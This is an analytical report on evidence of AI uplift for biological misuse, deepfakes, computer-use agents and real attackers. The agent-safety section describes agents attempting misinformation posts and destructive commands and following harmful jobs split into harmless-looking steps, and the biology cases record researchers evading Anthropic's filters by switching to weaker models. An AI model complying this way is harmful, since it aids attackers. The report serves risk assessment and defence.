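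In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who also work with SecureBio, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order, or to recognise common failures, would take weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions would take months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented would take years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and that relying on people's inexperience is therefore a poor security strategy.

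They base their time estimates on the experience of working scientists, and their other evidence is indirect. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in engineering biological systems. Many people can evidently learn this work, but most of them had teachers, and someone planning an attack can hardly ask a professor to check the results. The Active Site trial, which had no teachers, fits the estimates better for the easy skills than for the whole sequence. After 156 hours, most participants could handle small volumes and keep cells alive, but fewer than one in five could produce the virus.

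Scientific judgement may be a stronger barrier than manual skill, and AI still has trouble with it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents received everything the scientists had known at the time and had to propose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, and the other three met between 18% and 30%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. Their answers after a one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it.

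The benchmark may exaggerate how much judgement matters for misuse. Its criteria reward agreement with one laboratory's decisions, even when another choice might have been reasonable. Original research also demands more judgement than following a published procedure. The need for judgement is therefore likely to be a serious obstacle to making something new but a smaller one to repeating published work, at least until something goes wrong in an unexpected way.

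Other hands-on studies are rare, and Hong and colleagues describe them as very small, short or both. One is the ten-person Los Alamos pilot mentioned earlier, in which most volunteers without AI succeeded. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and incorrect answers from the model delayed some of them. Ten people are too few to tell which of the two explanations is right, but the pilot does show that the bad advice in the Active Site trial was not peculiar to one task.

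The evidence suggests that people fail both in planning and in hands-on work. Roughly half of the people who requested materials for the DNA task failed before the hands-on work began, and more than half of the rest failed afterwards. Better models should help with the planning mistakes, and they may help with some of the others if people can describe or photograph what went wrong. But Rodriguez and colleagues tested only the advice that newer models give, and no one has yet tested whether those models help a new group of novices in a laboratory.

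### Large gains on computer tests

Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio with 57 participants and eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and typically did one longer task under one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

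AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This widely repeated figure is an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 5% accuracy means odds of 1 to 19, and 17% means odds of about 1 to 5. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. That is a large improvement, but novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

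They nevertheless beat experts without AI on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, they scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2%. They scored 41.3% against 31.0% on a set about human pathogens. The experts scored higher in molecular biology, 32.5% against 25.3%.

The comparison favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Experts might well do better with more time. The result shows only that a patient novice with AI can match an expert's quick answer.

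AI did not help people with one long virology problem, on which they scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If so, AI helps novices on other tasks partly by finding the right source, which a well-informed friend could also do. The result is also hard to interpret because the participants' instructions accidentally left something out and the models refused some requests.

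The novices often did worse than the models did alone. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, nearly twice as much as the people using AI. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring helps on a test where the models are usually better than the user, but it would have been a bad strategy in the DNA task, where the models were often wrong.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the gains on computer tests were so much larger than in the laboratory largely because of how the tests are written. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that there is a problem, work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer. Mistakes also have worse consequences in the laboratory, where a wrong step can ruin days of work rather than lose a mark. Missing manual skill may also contribute,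 but the models failed even at the part of the DNA task that needed no manual work. The age of the models cannot explain the difference, because both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

A high score on a biology test therefore doesn't reliably predict what a novice could do with the model in a laboratory. It may better predict how much the model could help someone who already knows which questions to ask.

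### Trained biologists

AI developers have run their own trials with trained biologists and published the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. One trial in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview tested whether the model helps people write a detailed plan for making a virus that is difficult to make but already described in the scientific literature. Participants averaged 64% of the available points with the model and 37% with the internet only, a statistically significant difference.

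The plans still contained serious mistakes. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card's chapter on dangerous abilities, people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, and nobody produced a complete plan. The average was 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the even older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is the more capable of those two, so a difference of about one error between models may be due to chance.

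In an earlier trial, PhD-level biologists with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. The ratio for Mythos Preview is lower, at about 1.7, even though its users made fewer critical errors. Each ratio depends on how well the control group did, so we can't tell from ratios in different cards whether models are becoming more useful to experts. Error counts from the same task are more informative, and they suggest a modest improvement.

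Anthropic also asked people with biology PhDs to devise scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Neither they nor the model working alone produced one without critical shortcomings, but specialists in the relevant fields could consistently produce largely workable ones. Anthropic concludes that the model multiplies abilities people already have, which would make it most useful to experts.

More than a dozen specialists then examined the model directly and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists chose 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and no one chose 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The specialists praised the model's knowledge of the literature and how quickly it produced ideas. They also found it overconfident, prone to overcomplicated plans, and poor at telling good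 ideas from implausible ones. The agents in the LabBench study had much the same weakness.

Ratings like these are opinions about how much a model helps, and do not measure what anyone achieved with that help. Anthropic has had to rely on them more as its models reached the top of the automatic tests. For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons, but that it did not reach the threshold for helping expert teams develop new ones. The company called the second conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached a similar conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, relying heavily on the views of perhaps fewer than ten experts.

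Some other developers publish less. When Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 in 2025, it mentioned a trial with novices but gave no results. The missing results matter because anyone can modify an open-weight model, including to remove its refusals.

### Would experts become dangerous first?

There is a good case that AI will make trained people more dangerous before it makes novices dangerous. In the earlier invented example of a five-step chain, a novice has a 50% chance at each step, and help with one step raises the chance of completing all five only from 3% to 6%. The same help raises the chance from 33% to 59% for an expert who already has a 90% chance at each of the other four steps.

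Experts can also benefit from imperfect help. Many novices in the DNA task followed advice that a trained biologist would probably have questioned. And if a one-sentence hint can correct an agent, a person who can supply that hint will get much more useful help from it. OpenAI's 2024 trial gave some support for this, since the biologists' accuracy improved more than the students' did.

Those who consider expert uplift more important add that experts could do more damage. A novice who succeeds will most likely have copied something known, which doctors and health authorities may be prepared for, whereas a team with expertise might make something new. Anthropic's higher threshold refers to such teams and to weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic.

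The objection is that experts have less to gain, because many could already do a good deal of harm and evidently choose not to. Experts are also few, and by the simple arithmetic quoted earlier, novices are the greater danger unless their chance of success is below 1/1,500 of an expert's. In the Active Site trial, about 6% of novices completed the core tasks, so if experts nearly always would, a novice's chance at this part of the work is roughly 1/16 of an expert's. To bring the ratio down to 1/1,500, the remaining obstacles would have to reduce a novice's chance about a hundred times more than an expert's. That is possible, because the trial left out obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together, and it used a virus that is easier to make than dangerous ones.

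So there is reason to keep testing novices, because there are many of them, but to test experts sooner, because they start with more of the necessary skill. At present researchers test novices first. No published trial appears to have compared trained biologists with and without AI in a wet lab. Hong and colleagues cite several projects in which trained researchers worked successfully with AI systems, but we can't tell from these how the same researchers would have done on their own. The expert trials in the system cards stop at written plans, and trials with novices have shown that a gain on paper can shrink greatly in the lab. The gain should shrink less for experts, who know the equipment and can spot bad advice, but this is a prediction.

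Time is a bigger obstacle than money to running trials like Active Site's. That trial took four people more than a year, and its results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. By then, developers had replaced the models it tested. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading sets of biology questions. In April, Anthropic said it was supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills.

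### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the outcome of the Active Site trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasters' median predictions with the results.

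| Who predicted | Complete all core tasks, internet only | Complete all core tasks, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. But the groups of forecasters were small, and one trial with nine successes is too little evidence to rank them reliably. The error the groups shared is more striking, since the median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate.

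Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold spread. Because the answers differ so much, the median should be read as a summary of opinion, not as a measured risk.

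Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The estimates also moved closer together, but the trial's results were not the only possible cause, because the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then.

The forecasters would have reacted more strongly to a trial in which AI helped. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. The forecasters therefore thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the probability of an outbreak, presumably because an outbreak also depends on many other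 steps.

Most of them did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these predictions just after learning that their earlier ones had been too optimistic about AI, but before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many novices had failed with plans that could never have worked.

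## What do images, sound and video add?

Multimodal agents can, to some degree, examine a photograph of a failed experiment, forge a recording or use a website by looking at the page, none of which a text-only model can do. Researchers have measured effects on people only for forged pictures and recordings, which people often take for real. For reading images and operating computers, they have measured how models perform in tests, so any added harm has to be inferred from the scores.

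### Reading images

Written instructions leave out some visual knowledge, such as what healthy cells look like. A novice who can't judge that could photograph the dish and ask a model. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which novices with AI outscored experts, gives some idea of how good the answer would be. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, many of which include an image. Many of the questions came from obscure practical problems in the virologists' own experiments, and the developers tried to make them hard to answer with a search engine. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so it measures laboratory troubleshooting, not knowledge of weapons.

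The experts who took the test answered questions from their own sub-fields that they had not written or reviewed. In April 2025, AI Frontiers placed GPT-4o above 53% of them and OpenAI's o3 in the 95th percentile. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which beat every expert even though the test is so hard that it scored only 52.0%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored them all.

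The effect of the images is less clear. SecureBio charts scores on the text-only questions separately, but those questions may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to images. A cleaner experiment would be to ask a model the same question twice, once with the photograph and once with a beginner's description of it.

Two similar tests without images allow a rough comparison with the VCT. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on SecureBio's molecular biology test and 64.7% on its test about human pathogens. Going by the expert scores that Zhang and colleagues reported in the same subjects, the model's scores were 1.7 and 2.1 times those of experts, compared with 2.3 times on the VCT. Images do not seem to hold it back much, though the tests also differ in subject. GPT-5.5 also correctly interpreted two figures from an unpublished study that SecureBio's biologists showed it, but a figure prepared by scientists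 is much tidier than a beginner's photograph of a dish.

Most tests also give the model the right picture. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named test of research decisions, tests models on scientific figures in three ways. The model receives the figure alone, the whole paper, or nothing, in which case it has to find the paper first. Across the whole benchmark, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on its predecessor, which offered multiple-choice answers and more convenient materials. The harder version is closer to a novice's situation in the laboratory.

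Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* considers the VCT much more informative about biological risk than older tests because it targets tacit knowledge. AI Frontiers makes the stronger claim that a VCT score is a reasonable proxy for useful ability in virology. The Active Site trial counts against that claim, because participants with access to o3, which had a 95th-percentile VCT score, did no better than people using the internet alone.

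Many older biology tests no longer distinguish between models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report published in August (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), analysed them with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. It found that many tasks no longer helped to compare models, as happens when every model gets a question right. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, are relevant to real-world risks.

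A total score can hide such gains. If every model gets the same 80 of 100 questions right, an old model that also answers 5 of the remaining 20 scores 85%, and a new one that answers 15 of them scores 95%. The total rises by only 10 points, but the new model solves three times as many of the hard questions. Test scores don't measure how much images help a novice, however, and no published trial appears to have compared novices who could show a model photographs of their work with novices who could only describe it.

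### Can people tell what is real?

People are not good at distinguishing AI-made images, sound and video from genuine recordings, but the common claim that they can only guess is too strong. That claim is based largely on *As good as chance*, which combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants, from searches that ended in October 2024. Accuracy averaged 53.2% for images, 57.3% for video and 62.1% for audio. All three intervals included 50%, the score expected from guessing, but the audio interval ran from 38% to 83%.

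Stockner, Convertino and colleagues pooled 36 studies of still faces in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (2026). Their average was also close to 50%, but they concluded that people do better than chance.

Newer studies use newer generators. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed American adults 18 silent clips each, half made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) used 36 silent clips, also half synthetic. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested people on face pictures from one of five generators.

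| Study | Participants | Material | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *As good as chance* | 86,155 | Audio, images, text and video | 55.5% |
| Stockner and colleagues | 13,197 | Still faces | 56.1% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Film, historical and nature clips | 60% |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | Clips of everyday scenes | 62.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 524 | Single faces, before any training | About 57% to 89%, depending on the generator |

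The averages hide large differences between types of clip. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, people recognised 79% of the clips that animated a still image as AI-generated, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 made from a written description. Each method had only six clips, so the 43% may reflect those particular clips as much as Veo 3.

Fakes from newer image generators can be easier to spot than those from older ones. Guo and colleagues' participants were right 75% to 82% of the time when the fakes came from GPT-5, but only 57% to 58% when they came from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. The newer pictures tended to look too polished. However, the researchers used pictures straight from the generator, whereas a forger would keep the best of many attempts.

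There is less evidence on voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people told both AI-generated faces and AI-generated voices from real ones better than chance. But recognising that a voice is AI-generated is a different task from noticing that it doesn't belong to a particular person. Sarfraz and colleagues cite research in which people took a copied voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

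The material closest to a political forgery is in *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which collected five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. Viewers watching without sound identified 52.6% of the AI-made clips, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% for two other recent collections.

The viewers did better than chance. They called 52.6% of the fake clips fake but only 24% of the real ones, whereas people who were guessing would have called both fake equally often. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, the viewers' overall accuracy would be about 64%, close to what Xue and colleagues found.

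But 64% accuracy is of little use where fakes are rare. If 50 of the 1,000 clips in a viewer's feed were fake, and the viewer judged them as well as the people in the DF26 study, they would catch 26 fakes, miss 24 and wrongly call 228 genuine clips fake. About nine in ten of the clips they called fake would be real. Software offered little help. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on older fakes, and the best rated a fake clip as more suspicious than a real one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

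These experiments could overstate how well people spot fakes in ordinary life, because participants know that some of the clips are fake and look for signs, which people scrolling through a feed seldom do. They could also understate it, because a feed shows who posted the clip and what others say about it, and its videos usually have sound.

People who are too sure of their judgement may also spread more fakes. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study predicted their own scores accurately on average, but rated themselves above about 63% of Americans. Those who were more confident than accurate were more willing to share clips and more likely to judge them human-made. This is only a correlation, and most participants were reluctant to share anything; the average willingness was 2.4 on a seven-point scale.

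Short training can help if it matches the generator. Guo and colleagues gave some people a video and practice questions about the typical flaws in GPT-5 pictures, and their accuracy on single pictures rose from 82% to 94%. Among people who took a general course on all five generators, accuracy on GPT-5 pictures was about 75% afterward. Across the whole study, detection had not significantly declined five months later. However, people who see a fake online rarely know which generator made it.

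### Credibility and cost

*As good as chance* also covers AI-written text, which people recognised 52.0% of the time, slightly less often than video. But recognition matters much less for text. A false article can persuade someone who knows that AI wrote it, while a fake video of a politician provides little evidence once viewers know that it is AI-generated.

Visible flaws make a video less convincing. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,053 Americans watched a presenter explain viruses. Some saw a distorted picture or heard a distorted voice, and in the last experiment some got a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Visual distortions and flaws from the synthesis led people to rate the message as less believable, but had little effect on how much they learned.

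The researchers ran these experiments in 2023, with fakes that look crude today. As the flaws disappear, fakes should become about as believable as real recordings. These experiments don't establish whether either is more believable than text, because none of the three gave a group the same message in writing.

Video may have more influence on feelings. *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) combined 24 experiments on 20,685 participants from ten countries and found that deepfakes heightened emotions. Their effects on credibility and willingness to share depended on how much viewers knew about judging media.

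Video still costs far more to generate than text. Shykula and colleagues needed 3 to 33 minutes on one data-centre chip for each five-second clip, depending on which of three open-weight models they used. At those speeds, a minute of footage would take between 36 minutes and 6.6 hours, whereas a language model writes a page in seconds. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, that minute would cost about $2 to $20. This is far less than the cost of hiring actors and a crew, but it adds up for somebody who wants thousands of different videos. Cheap generation therefore helps a forger who needs one good clip more than an operation that depends on volume.

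### Dismissing true evidence

Fakes can also help people caught doing something wrong, who can claim that genuine evidence is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) explains how it could work at the International Criminal Court. A commander whose unlawful order is on tape might say that somebody cloned the voice. Even if the judges don't believe this, the claim may delay the case and force both sides into an expensive dispute between experts. The paper makes a legal argument about what could happen and doesn't count actual cases.

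The best experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). According to EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, more than 15,000 Americans learned about a real political scandal and then read one of several responses from the politician. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, even among voters of the other party.

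In one of the studies, 44% of people who read about the scandal said they would not support the politician. The false denial reduced this to 32–34%, the researchers report in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. When people saw the scandal on video instead, the denial mostly had no detectable effect.

So the measured dividend comes mainly from denying written reports, which politicians could do long before AI. Denials worked less well against video, but the paper appeared in February 2024, before any of the generators in DF26 existed. If viewers trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake, that trust may since have weakened, but finding out would require repeating the experiment.

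A case from Sudan suggests that people consider more than what the technology can do when they judge whether a recording is real. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions to a tweet that dismissed a genuine recording as AI-made, on the grounds that anybody could find samples of the voices and imitate them. Most people rejected this claim because the recording contained inside jokes and local slang that they thought no AI could produce. That reason will become less convincing as generators improve. People were also more uncertain about this tweet than about one carrying an actual deepfake, so the false denial may have created doubt without persuading many people.

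### Operating a computer

An agent that reads the screen and controls the mouse can use websites and programs made for people, including those that have no interface for automated software. It could run social media accounts, fill in forms or edit videos without anyone writing code for each site or program.

In 2025, multimodal agents seldom refused risky requests. *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 492 risky tasks in a simulated computer. In 238 of these, the danger came from the user's request, such as to post misinformation or run a destructive command. In the others, it came from something on the screen, such as a fraudulent website. The agents received screenshots, replied with mouse and keyboard commands, and had at most 15 steps.

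Another model judged from each agent's reasoning and actions whether the agent had tried the risky action, and an automatic check established whether it had succeeded. On the users' risky requests, the agents tried in 81% of cases and succeeded in 59%. Across all tasks, the figures were 85% and 60%. On social media tasks, they tried in 88% of cases but succeeded in only 22%, so the damage was limited mostly by the agents' lack of skill, which tends to disappear as models improve.

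The rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues favoured tasks that often triggered the risk, and they made some easier because the agents were poor at using computers. Some of the requests were also careless rather than malicious, such as publishing code without removing a password.

A newer paper, *MirrorGuard* (January 2026), reports a similar result on a different benchmark, OS-Harm, where the screen-reading agents GUI-Owl and UI-TARS-1.5 behaved safely on only 38% and 36% of the misuse tasks. GUI-Owl completed 10% of the tasks and UI-TARS-1.5 none, which again shows that an agent can attempt a harmful task without being able to complete it. The paper's proposed safeguard raised the safe share to 88% and 96%. Both agents are specialised for operating screens, so their scores are a poor guide to how the leading general models would behave.

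Agents find it harder to recognise a harmful job when it is divided into ordinary-looking steps. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this in agents that work through files and tools, mostly running on open-weight models. The coding agent Claude Code, running on the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder, went along with the harmful objective in 73.63% of cases. *SEAM* (November 2026) examines a related weakness in accidents rather than misuse. In its tasks, an agent can notice a danger, such as an allergy, only by combining two facts that look harmless separately.

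*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that dividing work among several agents let them complete more ordinary computer tasks, but without a matching gain in safety.

These tests don't measure uplift because they have no comparison group. A person can post a false claim by hand, and simple scripts have run fake accounts for years. Agents might still make the work much cheaper or harder for platforms to notice. To test this, researchers could give two teams the same budget on a simulated platform, one with agents and the other with scripts and hired staff, and count how many of each team's accounts the moderators had missed after a month.

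## What have real offenders gained from AI so far?

Evidence of what AI has done for offenders comes from AI companies, which report some of the misuse they catch, and from police, prosecutors and courts, who examine attackers' chat records afterwards. Unlike trials, which measure what AI could do for an offender, these records describe real people pursuing their own aims. But they have no control group, so they seldom show how the same person would have managed with a search engine.

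Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one of the most detailed company accounts, covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable and novel it has found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they show what some people have managed to do but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

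A company also sees only how its own models are used. In one of the cases below, Claude refused some of a group's requests, and the group sent them to another company's model. Anthropic did not report which model or whether it answered. Careful offenders hide their purpose, so the ones who get caught may be less careful than the rest. Anthropic's own interests could also bias its reports in either direction, because reporting many disrupted plots makes the company look vigilant but also shows how useful its product was to criminals.

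Anthropic judges how much AI helped offenders by the speed, scale and depth of their operations. These judgments are investigators' estimates, because nobody observed the same offenders working without AI.

Police records have a different weakness, because they cover people who attacked somebody and mostly miss those who asked about an attack and gave up. If 40% of adults asked chatbots everyday questions (an invented figure), about 40% of attackers would have used a chatbot even if it made no difference to any of them. Finding a chat log after an attack is therefore not enough to show that the chatbot helped. Investigators also have to examine what it contributed.

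### Five cases in biology

Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The company does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

| Research | What Claude did | Did Anthropic's filter block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Edited later research documents | Yes, for the original grant application |
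| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing, over thousands of messages | Only on the stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | No |
| A catalogue of animal venoms and software to optimise them | Helped to build both | Mostly not |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the computer work and progress reports | Mostly not |

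The chikungunya application came from researchers who appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. It proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator of the platform the researchers used returned within days. The research continued, and Anthropic infers from later documents that it had gone beyond a funding proposal.

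In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude's help was "primarily clerical". This is plausible, because the researcher used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, that cannot do expert-level biology. But the help Anthropic describes as clerical includes coming up with and designing studies, which most scientists would call research. Anthropic also thinks the group probably had physical samples of the virus, which no chatbot can supply.

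The clearest gain was in the smallpox-related case, where Claude Opus 5 wrote a grant application's central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and contingency plans in an hour. Scientists often spend weeks on a grant application, so this saved a lot of time. Anthropic does not report whether the proposal was good or whether it was funded, and a grant application is several steps away from a laboratory result.

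The idea that AI helps trained people work faster fits these cases better than the fear that it turns beginners into bioweapon makers. But the cases are weak evidence against that fear, because Anthropic chose the five examples and had filters aimed at novices trying to make known weapons.

### Why intent is hard to read

Research on how to weaken a pathogen often also shows what makes it dangerous. The smallpox-related proposal aimed to find out how a virus loses its ability to cause disease when one of its genes is missing. Anthropic notes that the answer would be equally useful for weakening a virus and for strengthening one. That is why its filter let the work through. The venom project's stated goal was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but its catalogue also covered substances that paralyse.

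Even if the scientist answers honestly, they might not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because nobody had told them the programme's purpose.

Outside experts were cautious about calling the cases a threat. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that all the pathogens involved already circulate in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement is not suspicious in itself either, since the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know the scientists' publication record, their funding,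 their institution's ties and whether the country had such a programme.

The scientists' secrecy is the most suspicious part. They hid where they were, and one told Claude to keep the names of toxins vague in progress reports. Koblentz agreed that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but thought that scientists in blocked countries might just want the best tools for their careers. A second expert told Gounder much the same anonymously. That motive explains the false identities well but not the vague toxin names, though there may be an innocent reason for those too, such as protecting unpublished work.

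The apparent link between risky biology and foreign governments in Anthropic's cases comes partly from where the company looked. All five cases involved people evading its restrictions on where Claude is available. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country might never have attracted attention.

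Anthropic reads the cases as a sign that state-linked researchers are getting around its controls. It does not conclude that Claude is about to enable a biological attack. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company with catching and publishing the cases but was troubled that it had done so voluntarily, with no US policy requiring such checks.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Of these, 70% think AI meaningfully increases the risk that somebody will develop a biological weapon, or will increase it within two to three years. The figure combines both views, so it does not show how many think the risk has already risen.

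### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck packed with fireworks exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The man inside, a US Army Special Forces soldier, had shot himself just before. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look into how much explosive he needed, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone anonymously, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The sheriff called the use of AI a "game changer". OpenAI replied that the information was already public and that ChatGPT had added warnings.

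OpenAI is probably right about most of it. One of the soldier's questions, listed in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company, was whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He could have found that with a search engine in seconds, and a Special Forces soldier may well have known more about explosives than ChatGPT's answers contained. Fortune (2025) reported that the explosion caused seven minor injuries and almost no damage to the hotel. The sheriff thought the soldier had planned something worse. ChatGPT may have saved him some time, but he did not end up with an effective bomb.

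A bomb destroyed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025, killing the bomber and injuring many other people. According to the Justice Department press release *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application showed that the bomber had researched how to make powerful explosions about four months before the attack. The press release does not describe the application's answers, so we cannot tell whether they were correct or whether the bomber used them.

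He also had human help. Prosecutors alleged that another man sent him about 180 pounds of an explosive ingredient, paid for 90 pounds more, and stayed with him for two weeks while they ran experiments in a garage. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Washington man supplied chemicals used in Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* reports that investigators found a recipe at the other man's home that was similar to the one used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The information was therefore available without AI. If the allegations are true, the accomplice provided the materials, company and some of the practice, which are all harder to get than a recipe.

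In April 2025, a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and wounded five or six others (accounts differ). Florida's attorney general says the accused man asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would meet more people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The state attorney's office released the chat logs to a local television station. According to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*, the logs include questions about what happened to other mass shooters and when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT appears to have given factual answers.

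OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had supplied "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged any harm (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). Each answer may well have been easy to find, since anyone can see when a student union is busy. The gun mattered more, and investigators say it was a former service weapon belonging to the accused man's stepmother, a sheriff's deputy.

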